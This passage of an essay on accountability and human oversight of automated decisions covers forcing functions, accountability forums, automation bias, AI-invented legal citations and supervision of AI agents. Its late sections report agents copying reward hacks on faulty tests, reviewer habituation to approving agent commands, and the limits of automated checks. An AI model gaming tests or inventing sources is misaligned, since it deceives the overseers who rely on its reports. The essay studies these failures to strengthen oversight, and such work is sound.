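Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make users think before they can continue. A screen might hide the AI's answer until the user asks for it, or make the user wait. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such features reduced overreliance on an AI more than explanations of its recommendations did. But people tended to like the designs they did better with less. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited most from the features, so a forced pause may do the least for the officers the agency worries about.

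The choice of question matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another answered what-if questions about changing a key step, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered neither. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Combining the two kinds may have been useless or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which suggests that asking officers which prompt they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

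On the benefits screen, a question about assumptions could be "What must be true for this refusal to be right?" rather than "Are you sure?", which gives the officer nothing to check. One answer is that the wages belong to this claimant, which she can check against the employer named on his payslips.

Explanations can also work better when incomplete. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, one with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 who corrected errors in short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, presumably because people had to work out the rest. But an officer needs the full reasons before she can explain a refusal. The agency could first show her the evidence and a partial explanation, then reveal the rest once she has formed a view.

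An experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the rule that disagreeing with a model shouldn't take much longer than agreeing. When 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI, they were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra effort. Many review screens require one click to accept a suggestion but a form to override it. If the agency wants a written reason for overrides, it should ask for a short one for refusals too.

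### Faces and stories

Radiologists often diagnose people they never meet. In *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination*, Turner and Hadas-Halpern (2008) arranged for the photographs of 267 consenting patients at one hospital to appear automatically when a radiologist opened their scans. All 15 radiologists said they felt more empathy, and they reported reading more carefully without taking longer. Three months later, they reread 30 scans in which they had reported an incidental finding, meaning something the doctor who ordered the scan hadn't been looking for. This time the scans came without photographs, and the radiologists did not report the finding in 80% of them.

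This result is striking, but the evidence is weak. The researchers chose scans in which someone had already noticed an incidental finding, so a second reading would probably have missed some of them even with the photograph. The Daily Herald mentioned a control group of radiologists who read scans twice without photographs, but the conference abstract gives no results for one. Health Imaging's *Patient photos spur radiologist empathy and eye for detail* reported 81 repeated scans, not 30. More findings also aren't always good for patients. A commentary in Diagnostic Imaging pointed out that small, harmless abnormalities can lead to more radiation, biopsies and anxiety.

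A much larger study, *Patient Photograph Association With Radiologist Recommendations for Additional Imaging* (2024), examined 60,543 reports on head and neck scans. When the patient's record displayed a photograph, the odds that the radiologist recommended further imaging were 15% lower, or roughly one fewer recommendation per hundred reports. The radiologists may have become more careful about sparing patients unnecessary scans, or they may have missed something. Nobody assigned the photographs at random, so patients who had one may also have differed in other ways. The researchers found no clear sign that the association depended on race, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

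A more practical use of photographs is to reveal when a file belongs to someone else. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* reports that in laboratory studies, photographs taken along with chest X-rays helped readers detect wrong-patient errors without slowing them much. But in *Impact of Patient Photographs on Radiologists' Visual Search of Chest Radiographs* (2016), ten radiologists looked at fewer points on the X-ray when a photograph was beside it, so a photograph can also draw attention away from the evidence.

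The benefits agency also had a wrong-person error, but a photograph wouldn't have caught it because wage records don't include photographs. The useful equivalent is to show the employer, address and date of birth from the wage record next to those on the claim, with any differences marked.

*Using Photographs to Bring Dignity to Patients and Help Clinicians Find Meaning* describes an intensive care unit where clinicians said that pictures of patients' ordinary lives reminded them whom they were treating. That reminder may be valuable in itself, but it isn't evidence of better decisions, and the broader research on how people respond to identified individuals is less reliable than its fame suggests. In a well-known 2007 experiment, people gave more to one named child than to a cause described with statistics. When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated it in 2023 with about 1,000 people, they found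 no such effect.

### Honesty pledges

Many official forms end with a signed declaration that the contents are true. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed at the top instead. Part of the evidence came from a car insurer, whose customers apparently admitted to driving about 10% further when they signed first. The change was cheap and easy to copy, and governments and companies took an interest in it.

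In 2020 Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and all five original authors reported six further experiments with more than 5,000 people, in which signing first made no difference. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. There is now no good evidence that moving the officer's signature to the top of the screen will help.

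Pledges themselves have done better. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. They used a tax game like the one Köbis and colleagues used. Ten of the oaths raised the share of income people declared, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved tax evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect. Neither experts nor the public could predict which would work best, so an organisation should test its wording before relying on it.

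These people took an oath once, before a short game in which they could gain money by lying. The officer gains nothing from a careless refusal, and she would have to make the pledge forty times a day. If her caseload makes proper review impossible, she would have to either falsely tick a box saying "I have reviewed this file personally" or fall behind. The agency could also use the signed statement against her. It would be better for managers to sign a pledge that officers have enough time to read the files.

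### Choosing friction and paying for it

Different mistakes call for different kinds of friction, so the agency should start from the errors it has found. If officers lacked a fact, the screen should show it, because a pause would only delay the same mistake. If they had the fact but followed the score, the agency can hide the score until they have formed a view. If a manager sets vague goals, the screen should state the consequences of those goals. Having to justify a decision to another person may work better than any of these changes, but the agency can't arrange that through screen design alone.

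Asking the officer a one-minute question about each of her forty daily claims would take forty minutes, about as long as she has for four claims. If only eight are heading for refusal, asking about just those would take eight minutes. The agency should add friction only to decisions that could seriously hurt someone, and reduce the caseload to make time for it. Otherwise, she will have less time to read payslips.

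People also get used to interruptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Clinicians were right to override some of those alerts, which were irrelevant, but people who are often interrupted for no good reason learn to click through. Approval prompts for AI agents have the same problem, at a much faster rate. Most of the experiments above lasted no more than two hours, so they didn't test whether a question still works in its sixth month. An agency can check by reading the answers. The question has stopped working if the officer types "wages over limit" in response to every question about assumptions.

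Keeping the stakes in view can also hurt the officer. Showing her a possible eviction with every refusal may be bad for her, particularly when the law gives her no choice. Cummings accepts that some distance is necessary in jobs like medicine and policing. The agency should show consequences where the officer can still affect them, because it would be cruel to make her read about children losing their home when she has no power to stop the refusal. It should also give her someone to talk to and regular spells of other work.

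The more serious objection is that vivid stakes can make decisions less fair. In a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants heard an interview with Sheri, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment. They heard no interviews with the other children on the list, some of whom had a stronger claim. About three quarters of the participants told to imagine how Sheri felt moved her ahead of other children, compared with a third of those told to stay objective.

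A photograph can also reveal somebody's race, age, disability or good looks. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), participants connected with Kiva, a charity that lets people lend small sums to borrowers, valued photographs for making borrowers seem human but worried about introducing too much bias. A lender may reasonably choose a borrower whose story appeals to them, but a public official may not decide claims that way. Stories have a similar problem, because they favour claimants who write well or have an adviser.

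The agency can reduce this risk by describing consequences in the same form for everyone. Before a refusal, the screen could state when payments would stop, how many people live in the home, whether there are rent arrears and how long an appeal usually takes. The officer should see the same kind of summary for both families who want the last hardship grant, even if only one sent a moving letter. These details can still sway an officer towards paying someone who isn't eligible, so the screen should keep them separate from the evidence about eligibility. For the man with the wrong wage record, the officer needs to know that he could lose his flat and that the employer on the record isn't his, but not what he looks like.

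## Requiring reasons and letting people challenge decisions

A screen can show the officer that the wage record lists the wrong employer for the claimant, but somebody still has to ask her why she refused his claim. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, uses the word *forum* for whoever can question her, judge her reasons and expose her to consequences.

An agency that publishes its model's error rate is open, but it answers to no one unless a particular body can question the figure. The agency must also face possible consequences, though these can come from another body. An ombudsman, for example, usually can't punish an agency but can expose a failure, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in officials. A conscientious officer may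 have the virtue even if nobody ever questions her.

### Choosing who asks

The benefits agency has several possible forums:

| Forum | What it is well placed to ask | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant | Whether the facts are right | Complain or appeal | May not know how the agency decided |
| The officer's manager | Whether she followed policy | Change her work or discipline her | May want more refusals, or faster ones |
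| A senior caseworker from another team | Whether the evidence supports the decision | Send it back | May share the officer's habits |
| A tribunal | Whether the decision was lawful | Reverse it | Sees only the people who appeal |
| An auditor or ombudsman | Whether many cases share a fault | Publish findings and recommend changes | Often can't enforce them |

Different forums apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. If the manager counts cleared claims and the tribunal looks for careful fact-finding, the officer will probably try to please the manager, who asks about her work every week. The person who sets her speed targets should therefore not also question her reasons.

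### Judging the process or the result

A forum can judge whether the officer made the decision properly or whether it turned out to be right. Tetlock and Mellers compare these approaches for intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Judging analysts by results can be unfair, because forecasts can fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen, and it gives them a reason to manipulate the measure. When division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose every year, they changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. Analysts could similarly improve their scores by making more easy predictions. But if a forum judges only the process, people may learn to produce paperwork that looks rigorous, and a dissenter who turns out to be right gets no credit.

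The benefits officer could have passed a process check that covered only whether she had opened the file. A check on results would have caught the mistake, though possibly after the man had lost his flat. It would also have counted against an officer deceived by a claimant's forged payslips. It seems best to judge officers by how they decide, and to judge the process and the managers who designed it by the results.

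Tetlock and Mellers also point out that accountability can change which mistakes people make without making them better at telling cases apart. Someone who fears missing a country that is building nuclear weapons will raise more false alarms. Similarly, an officer who has to explain only overpayments will probably refuse more doubtful claims, and one who has to explain only appealed refusals will probably approve more of them. The forum should therefore question a sample of both approvals and refusals.

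### Knowing beforehand that someone will ask

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how people's judgements change when they have to justify them. People thought most carefully and self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to an audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy, was interested in how people reached their judgements and had a legitimate reason to ask.

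Other forms of accountability can do harm. People who know what the audience wants tend to adopt its view, which saves them the work of weighing the arguments. People who have already committed themselves look for reasons they were right, and often become more rigid. People who think the audience has no right to ask may defend their view more fiercely or stop trying. In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Philip Tetlock says that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement, and that it is hard to extrapolate from the laboratory to politics.

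In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, students read evidence from a murder case. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Students who knew before reading that they would have to justify it avoided this mistake, but those who found out only afterward still made it.

The benefits agency could tell officers each morning that a senior caseworker will ask about two of their forty claims, chosen at random. At ten minutes a claim, this would take twenty minutes a day. The caseworker shouldn't reveal their view of the model beforehand. In *Accountability* (1985), Tetlock thought it worth studying a similar rule, proposed by the political scientist Alexander George, that leaders keep their views to themselves in structured debates. If a manager instead asked an officer to defend her refusals a month later, this would probably make her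 defences more confident without improving the refusals.

### Whether it reduces automation bias

Skitka's *Automation* shows how strong the bias can be when nobody asks for reasons. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although they knew the instruments were always right. They did so even though they underestimated the aid, thinking it gave correct advice about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. So warning officers that a model makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it.

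In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability would help on a similar task. Four groups of students each expected to have to justify something different: their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed, or how well they tracked a moving target. A fifth group didn't expect to justify anything. Students who had to justify their overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong recommendations. Having to justify speed or tracking brought no such benefit. So an agency that only asks officers why they are slow is unlikely to make them check the model more carefully.

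Professionals were harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that making pilots accountable in simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who *felt* accountable did better, whatever the researchers had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers couldn't assign people to feel accountable, and perhaps careful pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation.

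Other results are mixed too. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, except among students who had to answer for their mistakes. But BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that emphasizing people's responsibility for an AI-assisted hiring decision didn't help. This makes sense if the benefit comes from expecting to be questioned, because people can be told they are responsible without expecting anyone to question them.

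Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published experiments on accountability in people who work with automation, and ran a third with 40 participants. Those who expected an interview differed from those who didn't in how much they shared with an automated partner and in both partners' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The automation in all three experiments was much simpler than today's language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident text could make people defer more, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. An agency that requires reasons should therefore measure how the requirement affects its own officers.

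### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers are a hard test of whether personal answerability prevents AI errors, because they already have a coherent sphere of responsibility: a lawyer who signs a court filing has a duty to check it, can look up each cited case in minutes, can delete anything doubtful and must answer to the judge. Yet courts keep finding citations to cases that an AI system invented.

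In Mata v. Avianca, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim, and a colleague signed the filing without checking the cases it cited. ChatGPT had made up some of them, and when the court asked for copies of the opinions, the lawyers supplied texts that it had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fake cases after the court questioned them. Their conduct resembles the defensiveness that Lerner and Tetlock describe in people who have already committed to a position.

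Some later penalties have been heavier. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, disqualified three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, although only one of them had added the invented citations. That September a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fake. England's High Court has warned that lawyers who cite invented cases risk contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

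The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had more than 700 entries by the end of 2025 and was still growing. Many involve people who represented themselves, so the total is not a count of careless lawyers.

The number of cases can't show whether fines and embarrassment deter lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many invented citations lawyers caught in time. Manasco reasoned that if these penalties were effective, there wouldn't be so many cases to cite. But seven hundred bad filings would be 0.7% of 100,000 and only 0.07% of a million. The number could rise because lawyers are getting more careless, more of them use AI, or judges and opponents check more often. The database also omits fakes that nobody noticed. The cases do show that the risk of public disgrace doesn't stop every professional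 from signing something they haven't checked. To find out whether sanctions deter lawyers, courts could check a random sample of filings each year and publish the share with invented citations.

Law firms don't have to wait for that. A firm could require a second person to open every cited case before filing. At three minutes a case, checking a brief with 20 citations would take an hour. The author would then know while drafting that someone would check the citations, as Lerner and Tetlock's review recommends.

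### What jurors and observers expect of professionals

Lawsuits also make professionals give reasons, and professionals may adjust their decisions to what they expect a jury to accept. In a 2021 study, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed. When an AI had recommended standard care, doctors who followed it faced less risk of liability than doctors who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting it did not similarly reduce the doctor's risk.

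In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed version, the radiologist always made the same mistake, but about 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the bleed, 56% if the radiologist had used no AI, and 50% if the AI had missed it too. Participants were more lenient when told how often the AI raised false alarms, so hospitals have a reason to measure and record that figure.

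These judgements give a cautious radiologist a reason to follow the AI to protect herself from lawsuits. Suppose it flags 100 scans that she thinks are clear, and it is right about two of them. If she rejects every flag, two patients may come to harm, and a jury will hear that the AI had flagged their scans. If she orders more tests for everyone, 98 healthy people go through unnecessary tests, but few of them will sue. The extra testing may be worthwhile for brain bleeds but not for a slow, minor condition, yet she has the same legal incentive to order it in both cases.

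*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* warns of a similar effect in psychiatry, where clinicians may defer to the system because they worry about whether a decision is defensible, even though they remain formally responsible. The paper acknowledges that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited. In the interviews reported in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, most participants thought clinicians should bear ultimate responsibility for patients, but one doctor who signs the treatment orders asked how much of the blame for bad AI advice belongs to its developers.

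Observers also blame a reviewer less when the AI does more of the work. In a study published in November 2026, Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, had 300 adults without legal expertise read about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information. Each person read one of three versions and rated how responsible the reviewer and the AI were, on scales from 1 to 7:

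| What the AI did | What the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

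The reviewer in the middle version had the power to prevent the mistake, but participants rated that reviewer's responsibility more than a point lower than that of the person who did the whole assessment. In the last version, they held the AI more responsible than the person, although nobody can question an AI about its duties or make it face consequences. Liu and Li changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene at the same time, so they can't tell which of these mattered. Their ratings also combine blame, legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors. In the triage experiments described earlier, by contrast, a bad design hardly changed how people rated the nurse. Public opinion is therefore an unreliable guide to what a reviewer deserves.

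Courts can examine who had control over a decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents an article on Spanish and French law by Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, who argues that the person who signed may not have had effective control. On this view, poor oversight doesn't establish liability unless it caused the harm. A reviewer's lack of control also doesn't automatically make the provider or deployer liable, because a court still has to determine who controlled the relevant conditions. Hospitals and agencies could apply the same idea internally by accepting a well-reasoned rejection of the AI's advice as good practice, even if it turns out to be wrong.

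### What the claimant needs

The officer, the engineer and the manager didn't know that the man who lost his flat had never worked for the employer on the wage record. He could have said so in one phone call if the refusal letter had named the employer. The safeguards for significant automated decisions in Article 22C of the UK GDPR are information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result.

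The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), calls for information about the particular decision, not just a general privacy notice. The organisation should explain which factors contributed and whether data from another organisation influenced the outcome. A letter saying "your income is over the limit" might state the rule accurately, but it wouldn't help the claimant. A better letter would say, "We refused your claim because a wage record from this employer, for these months, put your income over the limit."

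People must also be able to give their side and supply evidence the organisation missed. If the claimant asks for human intervention, the reviewer needs authority to change the decision and should look at the original data as well as anything the claimant sends. Spot checks don't satisfy this requirement, because each person who asks has a right to human intervention in their own case. The ICO also wants organisations to keep a record of how the reviewer reached a view on the decision.

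Organisations have one month to act on a request and can take two more if the request is complex. The claimant lost his flat within two months, so the agency could have met the extended deadline and still replied too late. When a decision would stop somebody's rent money, the agency should keep paying until the review is finished. This would cost money because some people would challenge correct refusals to gain time, but the agency could set itself a short deadline and recover money from people who had deceived it.

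The agency should offer these rights even when an officer has properly reviewed the claim, although Article 22C doesn't require it. A claimant should also be able to appeal to a body outside the agency, because an internal reviewer may hesitate to overrule a colleague. It took an outside reviewer to overturn Cigna's refusal of van Terheyden's blood test.

### Errors that individual appeals miss

Individual appeals are poor at finding mistakes that affect many people. Suppose the name-matching fault causes 12 wrongful refusals a month, or 144 a year, and 5% of those claimants appeal, which is about seven people. If a different panel member corrects each case, every appeal succeeds, but nobody notices the pattern and the other 137 people still don't get the money they are owed. People with time, confidence or an adviser are also more likely to appeal.

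Appeals also tend to leave the rule behind a decision unchanged. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on how people can reverse algorithmic decisions usually starts with a target that someone has already chosen, such as credit or eligibility. The claimant can prove that the wages weren't his, but he may have no way to challenge the choice to match records by name.

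A forum can also make the same mistake as the agency. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax officials demanded full repayment from parents who couldn't document a small part of their costs. Parents appealed, but for years, until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law. Before then, more appeals to the same court wouldn't have helped them much.

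Collective complaints can help because an advice charity may see ten people with the same problem before the agency notices it. The agency could let charities submit such cases together and require the head of housing support to reply within a month. Under UK data protection law, a charity can complain on behalf of people who authorise it but not on its own initiative, which makes it harder to help those who don't know software affected their claim. Group lawsuits can force an organisation to produce documents and repay money, but they are slow, as the Cigna patients have found.

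Audits can find people who were wrongly refused but never complained. An auditor should look at a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, because the appealed cases aren't typical. The agency should also record the cause of every successful appeal. The ICO says frequent reversals may point to a problem with the system, but the cause can matter more than the rate. Two reversals for mistaken identity could be enough reason for the agency to look for every refusal where the employer on the wage record differs from the one on the claim.

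Once the agency finds the fault, it should reopen every affected decision without waiting for people to ask. Under Robodebt, Australia's government instead accepted defeat in individual appeals and kept billing everyone else.

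## Supervising AI agents that act faster than people can check

An agency can reopen a wrongful refusal because it is a single decision with a date and an officer's name on it. An AI agent's work is harder to divide into separate decisions. After one instruction, the agent may take hundreds of actions, such as reading files, updating a database, sending emails and making payments, before it reports back. If it takes one action a second and a supervisor needs ten minutes to answer an alert, it will have taken 600 more actions by then.

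A supervisor can still decide the agent's *mandate*: its goal, its permissions, its spending limit, the acts it must never perform, the conditions under which it must stop, and the events it must refer to a person. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, since 600 approvals at twenty seconds each would take more than three hours. Few of those approvals would be real decisions anyway, because opening a file or looking up a price means little by itself.

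### From approving to interrupting

Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software developers. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

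Most commands are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so using both checks would have blocked 89.6%.

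The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when a mistake could destroy their own work. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product is safe. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, accepts that people who face constant requests will just click "OK". But he points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it can resist malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

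In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans. This moves the work of reviewing an agent's actions from the user to an automated check, and moves part of the responsibility to Anthropic. Anthropic decides what the check blocks, so it should answer for that. The user still answers for the task and for leaving the agent to do it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing the actions themselves.

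Experienced users had already begun to supervise agents differently. According to Anthropic figures from February 2026, reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

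This can be a sensible way to supervise, but the figures don't show whether people stepped in soon enough. Interrupting also works only while people can still undo the damage. A developer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but an agency may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

Other developers check an agent's finished work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews from seven months in 2025, in which 400 people reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

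Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to approving as their workload grew. But they didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, and the agents received updates during the study. If the code improved, it would have been reasonable to approve more of it with fewer comments. The increase followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is some evidence against that explanation. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals, which would be worth doing under either explanation.

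### Agentic loafing

In *Agentic Loafing*, Issa, Petani and Glavas (2026) use the term for clinicians intentionally giving AI their authority to make decisions without examining whether they should. In the usual theory of delegation, a manager relies on monitoring, the threat of punishment and shared goals when delegating to an employee. They argue that delegation to AI reverses this, growing where all three are missing. Clinicians can then blame the algorithm for bad outcomes and take credit for good ones. They call this "risk evaporation" because accountability for a bad decision disappears.

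The argument goes far beyond its data, which consist of eight reports and white papers and 11 podcast episodes in which experts discuss AI in healthcare. The experts describe automation bias and unclear liability, but the researchers didn't observe clinicians handing over decisions, measure how often it happens, or follow a real case of harm to see whether anyone answered for it. Agentic loafing in medicine is therefore a plausible hypothesis that hasn't been established.

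Issa and colleagues also suggest that the most dangerous systems may be those just reliable enough never to raise an alarm. The results from Claude Code and the code reviews are compatible with this, since people seem to check less after many uneventful approvals.

### What a person can be responsible for beforehand

Users may reject plans much more often than commands because a plan gives them enough to form an opinion. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) build a theory of responsibility around decisions people make before an agent starts work.

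In their main example, the head of a research group has an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. It declines some meetings, each time for a good reason, such as a clash with another appointment. But students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, so by the end of the week most of the people it has turned away are students she is supposed to supervise. She could have approved every refusal without noticing the pattern. To prevent this, she needed to tell the agent beforehand that supervising students was a priority, and then review the week's refusals as a group.

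Baum and colleagues call such instructions a *normative agenda*, which is close to what this section calls a mandate. It covers the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the values and commitments that should guide it when the rules don't settle a case, and the events it must refer back to a person. The person writes the agenda, lets the agent work, inspects the results and revises the agenda. The values are easy to leave out because most software has a field for a spending limit but none for a value such as the importance of students.

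On this account, the professor's role gives her a duty to guard against certain harms, and she fulfils it by writing, checking and revising the agenda. If such a harm happens anyway, she owes the people affected an answer even if she did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues call this *strict moral answerability*. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did. The reply is that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions. Lauwaert and Oimann argue similarly about the driver with epilepsy, except that here the professor only has to answer. Whether she also deserves blame depends on whether she can justify or excuse what she did.

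Luck is a problem for this account. Two professors might take the same care and give their agents identical agendas, but only one agent receives a message from an impostor posing as a collaborator and sends out an unpublished paper. Only that agent's professor has a harm to explain. Baum and colleagues accept that their account redistributes luck without removing it. They reply that answerability doesn't depend on how things turn out, and that someone who couldn't reasonably have foreseen the problem has an excuse.

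In practice, nobody is likely to question the lucky professor. The unlucky one's excuse may also sound weak, because a missing instruction looks obvious once it has caused harm. An organisation can reduce both problems by questioning people about their mandates before anything goes wrong and by keeping a dated record of what they knew when they wrote those mandates.

The account is more vulnerable to the objection that an agenda may create only an illusion of control. A manager could file a well-written agenda and regular inspection notes while the agent does roughly what it would have done without them. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this risk and admit that their approach doesn't guarantee real control. They argue that it makes the pretence easier to detect, because the agenda has to contain reasons as well as rules, someone has to compare the agent's whole course of action with it, and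 the manager remains answerable even when the paperwork is complete.

Baum and colleagues conclude that if an organisation needs this kind of oversight for a high-risk agent but can't make the agent follow the agenda or can't inspect what it did, it should postpone using the agent. They think the evidence suggests that current systems don't yet meet these requirements. The theory therefore doesn't excuse careless deployment, but it offers little help to organisations that already depend on agents.

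### When agents copy each other

Baum and colleagues leave out cases where responsibility is spread across several interacting agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments showing that agents can behave very differently in a team. The agents worked on programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Their instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report that it couldn't complete the task as specified.

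Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated. When the record showed only honest work, 4% did.

Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In other experiments, in which only the label changed, most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system accepted the cheat. With a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was marked as accepted.

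All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Evidence on whether cheating carries over to new tasks was mixed. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But in networks of 256 agents, where cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, no agent cheated on the second.

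At a 7% rate of cheating, a team of ten agents has about an even chance that at least one cheats on a given task of this kind. A manager who tested the agents one at a time could easily miss this risk and conclude that they were fairly honest. If the system accepts a cheating agent's work, the others may cheat too. The manager could later reject that work and think she had solved the problem, while other agents copied it from the shared record.

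She therefore has to supervise the record and the team as well as each agent. When she finds a cheat, she should stop the team, find out which agents could have seen it and check their work. Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing the cheat from the record would also make sense, but Vaid leaves the question of whether that stops the spread to future research.

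### Singapore's framework

On 22 January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry announced guidance for organisations that use AI agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The guidance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). In the current text, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, asks organisations to limit the risks before launch, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly.

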